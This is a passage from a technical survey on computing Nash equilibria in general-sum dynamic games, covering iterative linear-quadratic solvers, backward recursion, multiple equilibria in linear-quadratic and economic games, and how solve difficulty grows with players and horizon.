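*An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics* (Fridovich-Keil, Rubies-Royo and Tomlin, 2019) compares the two approaches in a crossing game with two cars and a pedestrian, using 324 combinations of the initial step size and the largest change allowed per iteration. The linearised version reached the intended trajectory with many more of these settings, and its successful runs averaged 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.87 for the other version.

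The change of variables simplifies the dynamics but can make a convex cost non-convex. For example, a penalty on the difference between the vehicle's speed and a preferred speed is convex in the speed. In the new variables, the speed is the length of a velocity vector, and the penalty is not convex in that vector. Driving north and driving south at the preferred speed both incur no penalty, but the average of those two velocities is zero, which is penalised. In a roundabout game and an overtaking game, this penalty made the new solver unstable. The three researchers replaced it with a penalty on the distance from a point that moves along the lane at the preferred speed, and the new solver then converged more often than the old one. However, the new penalty changes the game, because it also makes a driver who falls behind try to catch up.

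Moving the nonlinearity from the dynamics into the cost can also change where the solver ends up. One can write the two-player game with linear dynamics $x=u$ and replace $(x-1)^2$ in player 1's cost with $(x^2-1)^2$. The players have the same choices and the same costs as before, but the quadratic approximation now includes all the curvature of player 1's cost, so a full step of the iterative linear-quadratic method is a Newton step. Without correction for negative curvature, a start at $u=v=0$ now ends at the false point $(-0.1,-0.1)$ instead of $(1,1)$.

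### Whether a local equilibrium is enough

Khakpour and colleagues accept that their solver finds only local equilibria. They use it to simulate drivers at city intersections, and argue that "a local equilibrium is all a simulator needs" to resolve each short conflict. They acknowledge that a game may have several equilibria with different passing orders, and that the starting guess influences which one the solver reaches.

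The argument is reasonable for a simulator, whose purpose is to reproduce what people do. Real drivers do not consider every possible manoeuvre, and when two meet at a crossing, either may go first. A method that found the global equilibrium with the lowest total cost could well be less realistic.

Khakpour and colleagues also have evidence that the approach works on ordinary traffic. They fitted the game to the recorded paths of 819 vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C., and tested it on 96 others. Given only each vehicle's route, the model had an average position error of 7.4 metres, compared with 11.7 for SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator. In a larger cross-validation, it was also about 0.3 metres more accurate than either a version in which each driver ignores how others will react or one in which all drivers minimise their total cost. Given the end points, it reproduced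 the order of passing in seven of eight cases in which one car waited for a gap.

They then checked the solutions by searching for a better plan for each driver in turn, with the other drivers' controls held fixed. In the runs that converged, 93% to 94% of drivers could not lower their cost by more than 1%. Including the runs that did not converge, the figure was 86% to 89%. Each search started from the solution and from two altered versions of it, so it could miss a very different plan that was better, such as letting the other car go first.

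The recorded traffic was also an easy test. Crossing vehicles usually stayed far apart, with a median predicted separation of 9 to 13 metres, while the penalty for a predicted conflict only matters at around 3 metres. When the cars hardly affect one another, their objectives conflict little, and a local solver is less likely to choose a bad passing order.

Khakpour and colleagues created harder cases by shifting the timing of 12 recorded pairs of vehicles so that both would reach the conflict point within two seconds of each other. With a typical weight on avoiding conflicts, 43% of the resulting 93 scenarios ended in a collision. Raising the weight tenfold and increasing the penalty on sharp turns reduced this to 12%. Adding a much stiffer penalty for contact eliminated the collisions.

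Khakpour and colleagues attribute the remaining 12% to the original contact penalty, which was low enough that hitting the other car could cost a driver less than braking. If they are right, a global solver would have produced those collisions too, and changing the costs was the right remedy. But they report searching for better plans only for the recorded traffic, so some of the simulated collisions may have been local solutions in which a driver would have done better to brake earlier. In those cases, the higher penalty may have helped by pushing the solver away from the local solutions.

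The starting guess needs more attention than it gets in the argument. During fitting, every solve began with each car driving to its destination as if the others were not there. If this guess tends to produce solutions in which the car that would arrive first also passes first, the simulator will show the same tendency whether or not real drivers do. Solving the same conflict from several starting guesses and comparing the passing orders with recorded ones would show how much this matters.

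The argument is weaker for a self-driving car than for a simulator, which controls every vehicle and so has them all follow the same local equilibrium. Because a self-driving car doesn't control the other vehicles, they may follow a different equilibrium. In the experiments by Engle and colleagues described earlier, robots that followed different equilibria of the same game usually collided.

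## Dynamic programming and where the backward recursion breaks

Dynamic programming computes what every player should do in every possible state, starting at the last stage and working backwards. It needs no starting trajectory or linear approximation, and an exact version would return a global equilibrium in feedback strategies. In practice, there are usually too many states to cover. In a game, unlike a problem with a single decision-maker, the recursion may also have to choose between several equilibria at a stage, and each choice changes the answer at all earlier stages.

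### One stage at a time

Write $V_k^i(x)$ for player $i$'s value function at stage $k$. After the last stage only the final cost remains, so $V_K^i=h^i$. At an earlier stage, if the state is $x$ and the players choose controls $u=(u^1,\dots,u^N)$, player $i$'s cost from there on is

$$Z_k^i(x,u)=g_k^i(x,u)+V_{k+1}^i\big(f_k(x,u)\big).$$

For a fixed $x$, this is an ordinary one-stage game. The solver finds a Nash equilibrium $u^*$ of it, records those controls as the players' rules at $x$, and stores $V_k^i(x)=Z_k^i(x,u^*)$. After doing this for every $x$, it moves to the previous stage.

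In the overlap game, where two drivers share the job of removing a one-second overlap, the state after A's move is the remaining overlap $s=1-a$. B's best response is to remove $s/2$, so the solver stores a value of $s^2/2$ for B and $s^2/4$ for A. One stage earlier, A minimises $a^2+(1-a)^2/4$ and chooses $a=1/5$, as in the feedback equilibrium found before.

If every stage game is solved globally, the resulting rules are a global equilibrium from every state. The proof is by backward induction. Suppose the rules are a global equilibrium from stage $k+1$ onwards. Then $V_{k+1}^i$ is the lowest cost player $i$ can achieve from there against the others' rules. If player $i$ deviates at stage $k$ by choosing $u^i$, its cost from there on is therefore at least the value of $Z_k^i$ at $u^i$. The stage equilibrium minimises $Z_k^i$ over all $u^i$, so no deviation lowers player $i$'s cost, and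 the rules are also a global equilibrium from stage $k$.

The argument fails if the solver checks only small changes within each stage. *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources* warns that a numerical optimiser may miss the best control when a value function is neither convex nor concave. The future cost $V_{k+1}^i(f_k(x,u))$ can have several local minima even when the stage cost $g_k^i$ has only one.

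### The size of the table

A computer cannot visit every point of a continuous state space, so the usual approach is to solve the stage game on a grid and interpolate between the points. The hallway game with three people has 12 state variables. With ten values for each variable, the grid has $10^{12}$ points. Solving a million stage games per second, a computer would need more than 11 days for one stage and about three years for all 100. At eight bytes per number, storing the three value functions for a single stage would take 24 terabytes.

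That grid would still be coarse, with headings 36 degrees apart. Doubling the number of values per variable would multiply the work by $2^{12}$, or 4,096. The game with two cars and a pedestrian has 14 state variables, so even with ten values per variable it needs a hundred times as many points as the hallway game.

Most published solutions that cover the whole state space are therefore for very small systems. The common-pool paper gives what its authors believe are the first feedback equilibria for a lake-pollution game with just two state variables.

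*First-Order Algorithms for Unconstrained/Constrained Dynamic Games and Identification of Linear Dynamic Systems* (Di, 2021) avoids the grid by using an approximate recursion. Like differential dynamic programming, the recursion keeps only a local approximation of each value function around the current trajectory. The solution is therefore only an approximate, local feedback equilibrium, and the method loses the main advantage of dynamic programming.

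### Choosing between equilibria of a stage game

When a single decision-maker has two optimal controls, both have the same cost, so the value function is the same whichever one the solver records. In a dynamic game, two equilibria of a stage game can have different costs, and the recursion has to store one of them, so the value function can depend on which one it stores.

Suppose the last stage is the two-player game with $x=u^2$ and $b>0.2$. Both $(1,1)$ and $(-0.9,-0.9)$ are global equilibria, and player 1's cost is 0 at the first and 0.6859 at the second. Let $s$ be the state in which the players enter this stage, and suppose it has no effect on anyone's costs. The players can still use $s$ to coordinate, for example by playing $(1,1)$ when $s\ge0$ and $(-0.9,-0.9)$ when $s<0$. The recursion permits this rule because each choice is an equilibrium of the stage game, but the rule makes player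 1's value jump by 0.6859 at $s=0$.

We can add an earlier stage in which player 1 can shift the state from $s_0$ to $s_0+a$ at a cost of $a^2$. From $s_0=-0.5$, player 1 shifts the state to zero at a cost of 0.25 and avoids a loss of 0.6859. From any $s_0$ below about $-0.83$, the shift would cost more than the loss it avoids, so player 1 leaves the state unchanged. Player 1's first-stage rule therefore also has a jump, even though the costs and dynamics don't change at that state. If the solver had always recorded $(1,1)$ at the last stage, player 1 would never have shifted the state. Both solutions are global feedback equilibria.

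The players' choice at a single point can even determine whether an equilibrium exists. Suppose they choose $(1,1)$ only when $s$ is strictly positive. From $s_0=-0.5$, player 1 then wants to move by slightly more than 0.5, but for every move above 0.5 there is a smaller one, still above 0.5, that player 1 prefers. Player 1 therefore has no best response, and the first stage has no equilibrium.

If the last stage has two equilibria at each of 1,000 grid points, there are $2^{1000}$ ways to select one equilibrium per point for that stage alone. A solver usually makes this selection without the user noticing. For example, if it uses the solution at a neighbouring grid point as the initial guess for each stage game, the equilibrium it records can depend on the direction in which it sweeps the grid.

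A wrong answer at the last stage also affects the rules computed for earlier stages. With $b=0.1$, $(-0.9,-0.9)$ is only a local equilibrium, but a stage solver that tests small deviations would accept it. The recursion would then store a loss of 0.6859 for player 1, and players following the earlier rules might put effort into avoiding a loss that doesn't occur in any equilibrium of the last stage.

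Some stage games have no equilibrium without randomisation, such as the earlier one in which player 2 wants to match player 1 and player 1 wants to be on the opposite side of zero from player 2. The recursion can continue there if it stores the expected equilibrium costs, 0.75 for player 1 and 0.5 for player 2. A solver that considers only deterministic choices has no equilibrium costs to store at that state.

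### The continuous-time equations

As the stages become shorter, the recursion turns into a system of partial differential equations, the coupled Hamilton-Jacobi equations. For dynamics $\dot x=f(x,u)$ and a game that ends at time $T$, they are

$$-\frac{\partial V^i}{\partial t}=g^i(x,u^*)+\nabla V^i\cdot f(x,u^*),\qquad V^i(T,x)=h^i(x),$$

where each $u^{i*}$ minimises player $i$'s right-hand side while the other players' controls stay fixed. The equations are coupled because the slope of each player's value function determines that player's control, which affects everyone else's costs.

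A useful model needs solutions that change only a little when the data change a little. *Semi-cooperative Strategies for Differential Games* (Bressan and Shen, 2004) shows that solutions of these equations generally lack this property when the state has two or more dimensions, because small perturbations can grow by an arbitrarily large factor in an arbitrarily short time.

A one-dimensional case shows how. Let $\dot x=u^1+u^2$, let each player pay half the square of their own control, and write $p_i$ for the slope of player $i$'s value function. The best controls are $u^i=-p_i$, and the equations become

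$$\frac{\partial V^1}{\partial t}=\tfrac12p_1^2+p_1p_2,\qquad \frac{\partial V^2}{\partial t}=\tfrac12p_2^2+p_1p_2 .$$

If $p_1$ and $p_2$ have the same sign, a small ripple of wavelength $L$ added to the value functions travels without growing. If they have opposite signs, which means that the players want to push the state in opposite directions, part of the ripple grows exponentially at a rate of $2\pi\sqrt{-p_1p_2}/L$. For example, final costs of $x$ and $-x$ give slopes $p_1=1$ and $p_2=-1$. A ripple of wavelength 0.1 then grows by a factor of about $4\times10^{13}$ over half a unit of time, as long as it remains small. A finer grid makes the growth faster because it allows shorter ripples.

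In several dimensions, the same thing happens along any direction in which one player's value rises and the other's falls. Such a direction exists unless the gradients of the two value functions point the same way, which they do not in most games.

*Small BV Solutions of Hyperbolic Non-cooperative Differential Games* (Bressan and Shen, 2003) gives conditions under which the equations for a one-dimensional state are well behaved and yield a Nash equilibrium. Bressan and Shen introduce their later paper with a game in which two companies advertise to win market share from each other. Applying the one-dimensional conditions to this game shows that it is unstable too, because one company gains when its share rises and the other gains when that share falls.

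The problem does not show up in linear-quadratic games because their value functions are always quadratic. The equations reduce to a finite set of ordinary differential equations for the coefficients, and a quadratic function cannot have ripples. This may also be why iterative linear-quadratic solvers run smoothly on games whose full equations are unstable, since they compute a quadratic solution at every iteration.

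Bressan and Shen conclude that, apart from a few special cases, Nash equilibrium is the wrong concept for feedback strategies in continuous time. This is stronger than their mathematics requires, because showing that solutions are extremely sensitive does not show that a particular game has no equilibrium. They also note that random noise in the dynamics has a stabilising effect. In a game with a fixed number of stages, the backward recursion remains well defined wherever the stage games have equilibria. But dividing a continuous game into ever shorter stages may not lead to a definite answer.

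The results are different when the game runs forever. In *Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games*, Bressan and Priuli study two players with a one-dimensional state and discounted costs. When the players want to move the state in opposite directions, which is the unstable case above, the equations can have one acceptable solution or infinitely many, depending on the costs.

They also show why a solution needs further checks before anyone accepts it. Suppose each player pays only half the square of their own control, so that doing nothing is free and clearly best. The value functions

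$$V^1(x)=-\tfrac12(1-|x|)^2\ \text{ for }|x|<1,\qquad V^1(x)=0\ \text{ elsewhere},\qquad V^2(x)=0$$

nevertheless satisfy the equations wherever they are smooth. According to them, player 1 should steer towards $x=0$ and will pay a negative amount for doing so, although no cost in this game can be negative. The false solution has a kink at $x=0$, and Bressan and Priuli exclude it with a condition on how trajectories behave near kinks. A solver that checks only the differential equations would accept it, much as a solver of first-order conditions accepts a maximum.

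### Linear games with several answers

Games with linear dynamics can also have multiple equilibria. A finite-horizon linear-quadratic game usually has one feedback equilibrium, but its infinite-horizon version may have several. Salizzoni and colleagues connect the two cases by treating the backward recursion as a dynamical system. Each step takes the matrices $P_{k+1}^i$ that define the players' value functions and returns $P_k^i$. If a step returns the matrices unchanged, the corresponding rules are a stationary equilibrium of the infinite-horizon game, and every equilibrium in stationary linear rules arises this way.

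Their main example has two players and a single state that grows fivefold at every stage if nobody acts:

$$x_{k+1}=5x_k+u_k^1+u_k^2 .$$

Player 1's stage cost is $x^2+(u^1)^2$ and player 2's is $x^2+2(u^2)^2$. The game has three equilibria. Solving the equations gives the following rules and total costs when the game starts at $x=1$ without noise.

| Who does most of the work | Player 1's rule | Player 2's rule | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost |
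|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | $-4.70x$ | $-0.10x$ | 24.0 | 1.1 |
| Player 2 | $-0.22x$ | $-4.57x$ | 1.1 | 44.7 |
| Both | $-2.21x$ | $-2.46x$ | 6.6 | 14.7 |

At least one player must keep the state from diverging, and each would rather the other did it. If one player already supplies nearly all the control effort, the other gains little by contributing.

Salizzoni and colleagues ran the recursion from a million combinations of final costs, and it always converged to one of the three equilibria, depending on those costs. If both players' final cost is $x^2$, a long enough recursion leads to the equilibrium in which player 1 exerts most of the control effort. Raising player 2's final cost to $10x^2$ leads to the one in which player 2 does. So a cost that applies only at the end can determine which player exerts more effort from the start, however long the game is.

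The recursion almost never produces the shared equilibrium. It does so if the final costs are that equilibrium's own value functions, but setting them requires knowing the equilibrium beforehand. Even then, any small error grows by a factor of about 1.67 per stage, so rounding errors eventually push a long recursion away from the equilibrium.

In some larger games the recursion does not converge. In simulations with random matrices, Salizzoni and colleagues found that it always converged when the state had one dimension, but less often as the dimension grew. Some runs stayed within bounds without converging, while others appeared to repeat a cycle. They prove that an exact cycle is an equilibrium in which the players rotate through a fixed sequence of rules. The evidence that such cycles exist is only numerical, and a very slow drift could look the same.

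A cycle can be a problem for a controller that replans at every stage and carries out only the first step of each plan. The full sequence of rules stabilises the system, but a single rule used on its own may not. In one simulated cycle of five rules, repeating one of them would make the state grow by a factor of about 3.2 per stage.

Nortmann, Sassano and Mylvaganam (2024), in *Feedback Nash equilibria for scalar N-player linear quadratic dynamic games*, prove that a game with $N$ players and a single, strongly unstable state has $2^N-1$ equilibria in linear rules. Their formula for the rules suggests that each player makes either a large correction or hardly any, with one equilibrium for every possible group of players making large corrections, except the empty group. If the state is stable without any control, and no player gains from pushing it away from zero, the equilibrium is unique.

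### Prices, carbon and lakes

Economists met this problem in the sticky-price duopoly studied by Fershtman and Kamien (1987), where two firms sell the same good and its price adjusts only gradually to the amount they produce. The model is linear-quadratic, so it is natural to look for linear rules. Tsutsui and Mino showed in 1990 that it also has nonlinear equilibria, and *Selection of a Markov perfect Nash equilibrium* describes the resulting choice as one among infinitely many equilibria.

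Some of the nonlinear equilibria come close to the outcome of two firms that collude, although the firms have made no agreement. *On a Nonlinear Feedback Strategy Equilibrium of a Dynamic Game* finds the same in a game where the open-loop and linear feedback equilibria both coincide with ordinary one-off competition. Someone who computed only those two might well conclude from their agreement that the game had a single outcome.

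The extra equilibria arise because an infinite-horizon game has no final cost. With one state variable and identical players, the first-order condition expresses the slope of the value function in terms of the players' common rule. Differentiating the Hamilton-Jacobi equation then gives a first-order differential equation for the rule, whose solutions have one free constant that a final cost would fix.

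Jaakkola and Wagener (2026), in *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games*, work this out for a standard model of climate policy. Each of $N$ countries gains $a-a^2/2$ from emitting at rate $a$ and loses $x^2/2$ from the carbon stock $x$, in suitably scaled units. The stock decays at rate $\delta$ and the countries discount the future at rate $\rho$. Wherever a common rule $a=\phi(x)$ is smooth and lies strictly between no emissions and the maximum, it must satisfy

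$$\phi'(x)=\frac{(\rho+\delta)(\phi(x)-1)+x}{(2N-1)\phi(x)-(N-1)-\delta x}.$$

Many solutions of this equation cover only part of the range of possible stocks. Following Tsutsui and Mino, earlier work called some of them equilibria, but this claim is incomplete. If a country can push the stock outside the range where the rules are defined, we can't determine whether it would gain by doing so. These candidates are local in the state, whereas a local Nash equilibrium is local in the players' strategies. In *Non-linear strategies in a linear quadratic differential game*, Rowat did not restrict candidates to part of the state space and still found a condition under which there is a continuum of nonlinear equilibria.

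Jaakkola and Wagener instead allow the rules to jump. They state exactly which jumps are compatible with equilibrium, then join pieces of different solutions into rules that cover every possible stock. For their parameter values, the only equilibrium without jumps is the linear one, with emissions cut off at zero when the stock is high. Most earlier work concentrated on this equilibrium. From every starting stock, all countries do at least as well in any other symmetric equilibrium whose value function is continuous. In a stylised calibration with five major powers, the best equilibrium closes between 50% and 100% of the welfare gap between the linear equilibrium and full cooperation.

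The good equilibria rely on a threat built into the rules. Countries keep the stock low because, if it rose slightly, they would all emit a little more and the stock would drift towards a much worse steady state. Each country could reverse a small rise, but given the others' rules it would not want to.

In other equilibria the value function itself jumps, as it does at $s=0$ in the two-player example. Jaakkola and Wagener prove that a value can jump only where no single player can bring the state back from the bad side to the good side. In the example, player 1 can no longer change $s$ once the last stage begins, and the value jumps. One stage earlier, player 1 can still move $s$ across zero at a cost, and the value function has no jump. In the climate model, a value can jump at a high carbon stock if the other countries emit so much that one country could not stop the rise even by emitting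 nothing. Emitting heavily is then a best response to the other countries' heavy emissions.

These results cover symmetric equilibria with a single state variable, and the calibration is illustrative. But they show that searching for a smooth solution can return a valid global equilibrium that is among the worst available.

In the shallow-lake game the dynamics are nonlinear too. Farms around a lake benefit from activities that release phosphorus into it, and all of them suffer as the water deteriorates. Phosphorus stored in the mud returns to the water once the level is high enough. In scaled units, with $u$ for the total inflow, the level follows

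$$\dot x=u-bx+\frac{x^2}{x^2+1}.$$

For Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, the common-pool paper uses estimates that give $b\approx0.6$ when the stock of phosphorus in the mud is held fixed. As the inflow slowly rises past about 0.102, the level jumps from roughly 0.41 to 1.02. The inflow then has to fall below about 0.090 to restore clear water.

For some parameter values, the open-loop game has one clear and one polluted steady state, and the starting level of pollution determines which one the lake reaches. For the same values, Dockner and Wagener found a feedback equilibrium whose only steady state is clear, so even a polluted lake recovers. But Kossioris, Plexousakis and colleagues (2008), in *Feedback Nash equilibria for non-linear differential games in pollution control*, report that the best feedback equilibrium is in general worse than the open-loop one. Their rules cover only part of the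 state space, whereas Dockner and Wagener's rule covers all of it and contains a jump. This difference may account for part of the disagreement.

The common-pool paper computes such equilibria by alternately updating the rule and the value function. From a guess at the value function, it solves the Hamilton-Jacobi equation and the first-order condition at each grid point to get a rule. It then simulates the lake under that rule to get a new value function. If a grid point has several solutions, early rounds use the one closest to the previous rule, and later rounds use the one that best fits the estimated slope of the value function. This method handles kinks and jumps that standard methods cannot. It can still miss better equilibria, and the paper describes finding all of them as an open problem.

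### Why a correct feedback equilibrium can fail an open-loop test

Even when the recursion has worked perfectly, a feedback equilibrium may look wrong if the test holds the other players' control sequences fixed instead of their rules. A player may then seem to gain by deviating, as in the overlap game earlier. The first-order conditions show where this apparent gain comes from.

Let $\lambda_k^i$ be the rate at which player $i$'s remaining cost rises with the state at stage $k$, and let $\pi_k^j$ be player $j$'s rule. If the state changes, the other players' controls change too, so

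$$\lambda_k^i=\nabla_xg_k^i+\Big(\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}\lambda_{k+1}^i+\sum_{j\ne i}\Big(\frac{\partial\pi_k^j}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}\psi_k^{ij},\qquad \psi_k^{ij}=\nabla_{u^j}g_k^i+\Big(\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial u^j}\Big)^{\!\top}\lambda_{k+1}^i .$$

The first two terms are the open-loop recursion. The sum adds the effect of the other players' reactions, and $\psi_k^{ij}$ measures how sensitive player $i$'s cost is to player $j$'s control. Player $i$'s own reaction does not appear because, at an equilibrium, a small change in player $i$'s control has no first-order effect on that player's cost. Holding the other players' controls fixed makes the sum zero.

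At the feedback equilibrium of the overlap game, $a=0.2$ and $b=0.4$. With $b$ held fixed, the slope of A's cost in $a$ is $2a-2(1-a-b)=-0.4$, so A seems to gain by doing more. But B's rule is to remove half of what A leaves, so B does half a unit less for every unit A adds. A's cost rises at a rate of 0.8 per unit that B stops removing, which adds 0.4 to the slope and brings it to zero.

Testing a feedback equilibrium therefore requires letting one player search for a better strategy while the others continue to respond according to their fixed rules.

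The two tests are much closer in two-player zero-sum games. There, player $i$'s cost is the negative of player $j$'s, so $\psi_k^{ij}$ is the negative of the quantity that player $j$'s own first-order condition sets to zero. The reaction term vanishes. For example, suppose that B now adds $b$ seconds to the overlap, and that A minimises and B maximises

$$a^2+(1-a+b)^2-3b^2 .$$

If both commit in advance, the equilibrium is $a=0.6$ and $b=0.2$. If B moves second and responds to A, B's best rule is $b=(1-a)/2$. A then minimises $a^2+1.5(1-a)^2$, which again gives $a=0.6$ and $b=0.2$, so anticipating B's response no longer leads A to do less.

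Gupta and colleagues extend this agreement from linear-quadratic games to local equilibria of zero-sum games with nonlinear dynamics and nonconvex costs. They prove that the trajectory of any local feedback equilibrium satisfies the first- and second-order necessary conditions for a local open-loop equilibrium. If the trajectory passes the stricter second-order test for feedback strategies, it is a local open-loop equilibrium. They also prove that a local open-loop equilibrium satisfies the first-order conditions for a feedback equilibrium, though it may not be one.

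This is useful because open-loop equilibria take much less computation to find. In a zero-sum game, an open-loop solver can supply a candidate solution for the feedback game. The first-order result still holds if each player's controls have fixed upper and lower limits, provided that every active limit has a positive multiplier. A control at such a limit does not respond to small changes in the state, so the reaction term is still zero. The argument may fail with more general constraints on the state.

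## Why more players and longer horizons make it worse

Adding players or stages to a game makes each solver run take longer and can create more points where the solver stops short of a global equilibrium. Computing time usually grows as a power of the number of players, and better software has reduced it considerably. The number of stopping points can grow exponentially, and a faster solver does not reduce their number.

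### The cost of one solve

The work per stage in the iterative linear-quadratic method of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues grows as $N^3n^3$, where $N$ is the number of players and $n$ is the number of state variables. Each new car in a traffic game increases both, so going from three cars to six can multiply the work per stage by $2^6$, or 64. Doubling the number of stages only doubles the work.

The journal paper *ALGAMES* (2021) estimates that the work per iteration of the Newton-type solver ALGAMES grows with the cube of the number of players and linearly with the horizon. It also gives measured times for ALGAMES and the iterative linear-quadratic method. Imran and colleagues timed their planner, which lists the ways robots can pass one another and then solves a game for the most promising ones. *Strategically Robust Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization* (Qin, Lanzetti and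 colleagues, 2026) gives times for a planner for small aircraft. The table shows typical solve times in milliseconds.

| Solver and game | 2 players | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAMES, merging | 38 | 89 | 860 | | | |
| ALGAMES, intersection | 50 | 116 | 509 | | | |
| Iterative linear-quadratic, merging | 104 | 197 | 705 | | | |
| Iterative linear-quadratic, intersection | 752 | 362 | 1,905 | | | |
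| Passing-order planner, robots | | 44 | 74 | 232 | 1,269 | |
| Potential-function planner, aircraft | 12–45 | | 95 | | | 1,356 |

The computers and games differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are useful. If solve time grew with the cube of the number of players, going from two players to four would multiply it by 8. ALGAMES took 10 times as long at the intersection and 23 times as long in the merging game, probably because the larger games also needed more iterations. At the intersection, the linear-quadratic solver was slower with two players than with three because the two-player case needed a stiffer collision penalty.

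The aircraft game is close to the easiest kind of dynamic game because its dynamics are linear and it has a potential function, which lets the planner minimise a single function. Even so, going from four aircraft to eight made planning take 14 times as long. Zhang and Tsiotras's average replanning time of 120 milliseconds for six race cars is therefore a considerable achievement.

Imran and colleagues also timed each part of their planner. Going from three robots to six increased the time spent solving games from 28 to 308 milliseconds, a factor of 11, and the time spent scoring combinations of passing directions from 0.35 to 624 milliseconds, a factor of about 1,800. Scoring time grows faster because $N$ robots with $M$ possible routes each have $M^N$ combinations, and $M$ itself grows with $N$. At six robots, listing and ranking the alternatives took three times as long as solving the games.

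Uncertainty about what the other players want similarly multiplies the computation. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner for a vehicle that does not know the others' intentions. Four other vehicles with two possible intentions each produce 16 versions of the game. The planner solved them in parallel and still took a median of 2.14 seconds per replan.

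### More places to stop

Zhang and Tsiotras write that the decision space grows exponentially with the number of players and the horizon. This is true of the number of ways to combine a few alternatives per player and stage, but not of the number of variables. In their 20-stage traffic games, for example, each car adds 120 states and controls. The two-player game with $x=u^2$ shows how the growth in combinations affects a solver.

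Suppose the players play that game $T$ times, with a new pair of controls at each stage and no effect of one stage on another. Each player's total cost is the sum of their stage costs. A profile is then stationary exactly when it is stationary at every stage, and the same holds for local and global equilibria. Each stage has three stationary points, with both controls at $1$, $-0.1$ or $-0.9$, so the whole game has $3^T$. If $b$ is below 1.76, two of the three are local equilibria, so the whole game has $2^T$ local equilibria. Only the one with every control equal to 1 is global when $b$ is below 0.2, but all $2^T$ are global from $b=0.2$ up to 1.76.

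Now suppose gradient play starts each stage at $u=v$, with the shared value drawn independently and uniformly between $-1$ and $1$. A stage that starts above $-0.1$ ends at $1$, and a stage that starts below ends at $-0.9$. Each stage has a 0.55 probability of starting above $-0.1$, so all $T$ stages reach $1$ with probability $0.55^T$.

From the same starts, Newton's method with full steps ends at $-0.1$ whenever $u$ begins between about $-0.46$ and $0.39$, which is 43% of the time. If it ends there at even one stage, the result is not a local equilibrium.

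| Stages | Stationary points | Local equilibria | Gradient play reaches all ones | Newton's method reaches any local equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 55% | 57% |
| 5 | 243 | 32 | 5% | 6% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,024 | 0.25% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 1,048,576 | 0.0006% | 0.0015% |

Adding players has the same effect as adding stages. With $M$ separate pairs playing over $T$ stages, the exponent becomes $MT$. Four pairs and ten stages give about 1.1 trillion local equilibria, and gradient play reaches all ones about once in 24 billion runs.

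As in the one-stage game, missing all ones is a failure at $b=0.1$ but not at $b=0.3$. Even at $b=0.1$, the profile is wrong only at some stages. With ten stages, an average of 4.5 end at $-0.9$, and player 1 could save about 0.33 at each.

### Why the count overstates the difficulty

Because the stages don't affect one another, nobody needs to search $2^T$ combinations. Solving each stage separately from a few starting points would almost certainly find $1$ every time, and the work would grow only in proportion to $T$. The exponential count becomes an obstacle when the stages interact too strongly to be solved separately, but weakly enough that the alternatives still exist.

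Strong interaction can remove nearly all of them. Suppose player 1 also pays $c(u_{k+1}-u_k)^2$ for changing its control from one stage to the next. With two stages, subtracting one first-order condition from the other shows that the controls can differ only if

$$u_1^2+u_1u_2+u_2^2=0.91-c .$$

The left-hand side is never negative, so if $c$ is above 0.91, both controls must be equal and only three of the nine stationary points remain. With ten stages, a similar argument shows that any $c$ above 18.6 leaves three of the 59,049 stationary points, two of which are local equilibria. If $c$ is very large, gradient play first pulls all the controls to their average, and that average determines where they end up. The chance of reaching all ones then rises from 0.25% to about 71%.

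Published games are often closer to this case. The hallway game has 100 stages, yet its 500 random starts led mainly to three clusters of trajectories. Zhang and Tsiotras reached a 98% success rate in eight-car games with up to ten starts. If every start had the same chance of success, that chance would be about one in three, far above the 0.4% for Newton's method in the ten-stage example. Zhang and Tsiotras attribute the falling success rates in their other traffic benchmark to an "exponential proliferation" of false stationary points. That is plausible, but they did not count the points, and larger games with tighter constraints are also harder to solve for other reasons.

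The evidence from linear-quadratic games with many players is mixed. *An α-potential linear approximation for LQ differential games* (2026) compares several solvers and starting points in games with up to 13 players. Policy iteration needed roughly four times as many iterations at 13 players, and about 25% of its results were invalid, while Newton–Raphson gave fewer invalid results as players were added. Any two combinations of solver and starting point found the same equilibrium more than 98% of the time.

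The agreement does not show that each game had only one equilibrium. Nortmann and colleagues proved that some games have $2^N-1$ equilibria, which is 8,191 for 13 players. The solvers may tend to reach the same equilibria and miss others, much as the backward recursion of Salizzoni and colleagues almost never reached one of three. *An α-potential linear approximation for LQ differential games* itself concludes that changing the solver or the starting point is of limited use for exploring several equilibria.

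The number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of players in games whose players all interact. *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem* finds this growth in a game where people do better by avoiding the crowd. In a simple version, 20 people choose between two bars and each prefers the emptier one. Every even split is an equilibrium, and there are 184,756 of them. They differ only in who goes where, so finding any one of them is enough.

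### How an early control affects a long simulation

Long horizons can create local minima even when a player has only one decision to make. Suppose a player chooses a starting state $u$ between $-1$ and $1$, after which the state follows

$$x_{k+1}=2x_k^2-1$$

with no further control. The player wants the final state to be zero, and pays its square plus $0.01u^2$. After ten steps the final state is a polynomial of degree 1,024 in $u$, and it crosses zero 1,024 times. Each crossing produces a local minimum of the cost, and only the two closest to $u=0$ are global.

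The final state is also extremely sensitive to $u$. Starting from $u=1$, the state stays at 1, but starting one millionth lower gives a final state of about 0.12. For a solver that relies on the slope at its current guess, that slope is therefore accurate only over a tiny distance.

This matters most for **single shooting**, in which the solver treats only the controls as unknowns and simulates the whole trajectory for every guess. An early change then passes through all the later stages, and each one multiplies its effect. In the example, each step can multiply a small change by up to 4, so ten steps can multiply it by up to about a million. Qin and colleagues use single shooting without this trouble because their aircraft model adds each control to the position, so nothing amplifies an early change.

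**Multiple shooting** treats the states as unknowns too, and adds the dynamics as equations that the solver must satisfy by the end. Each equation links only two neighbouring stages, so the largest slope the solver works with in the example is 4 instead of a million. ALGAMES and the solvers of Zhang and Tsiotras use this method, and exploit the sparsity described earlier to handle the extra variables. The iterative linear-quadratic method simulates the whole trajectory, but it applies feedback rules during the simulation, which can correct some of the drift.

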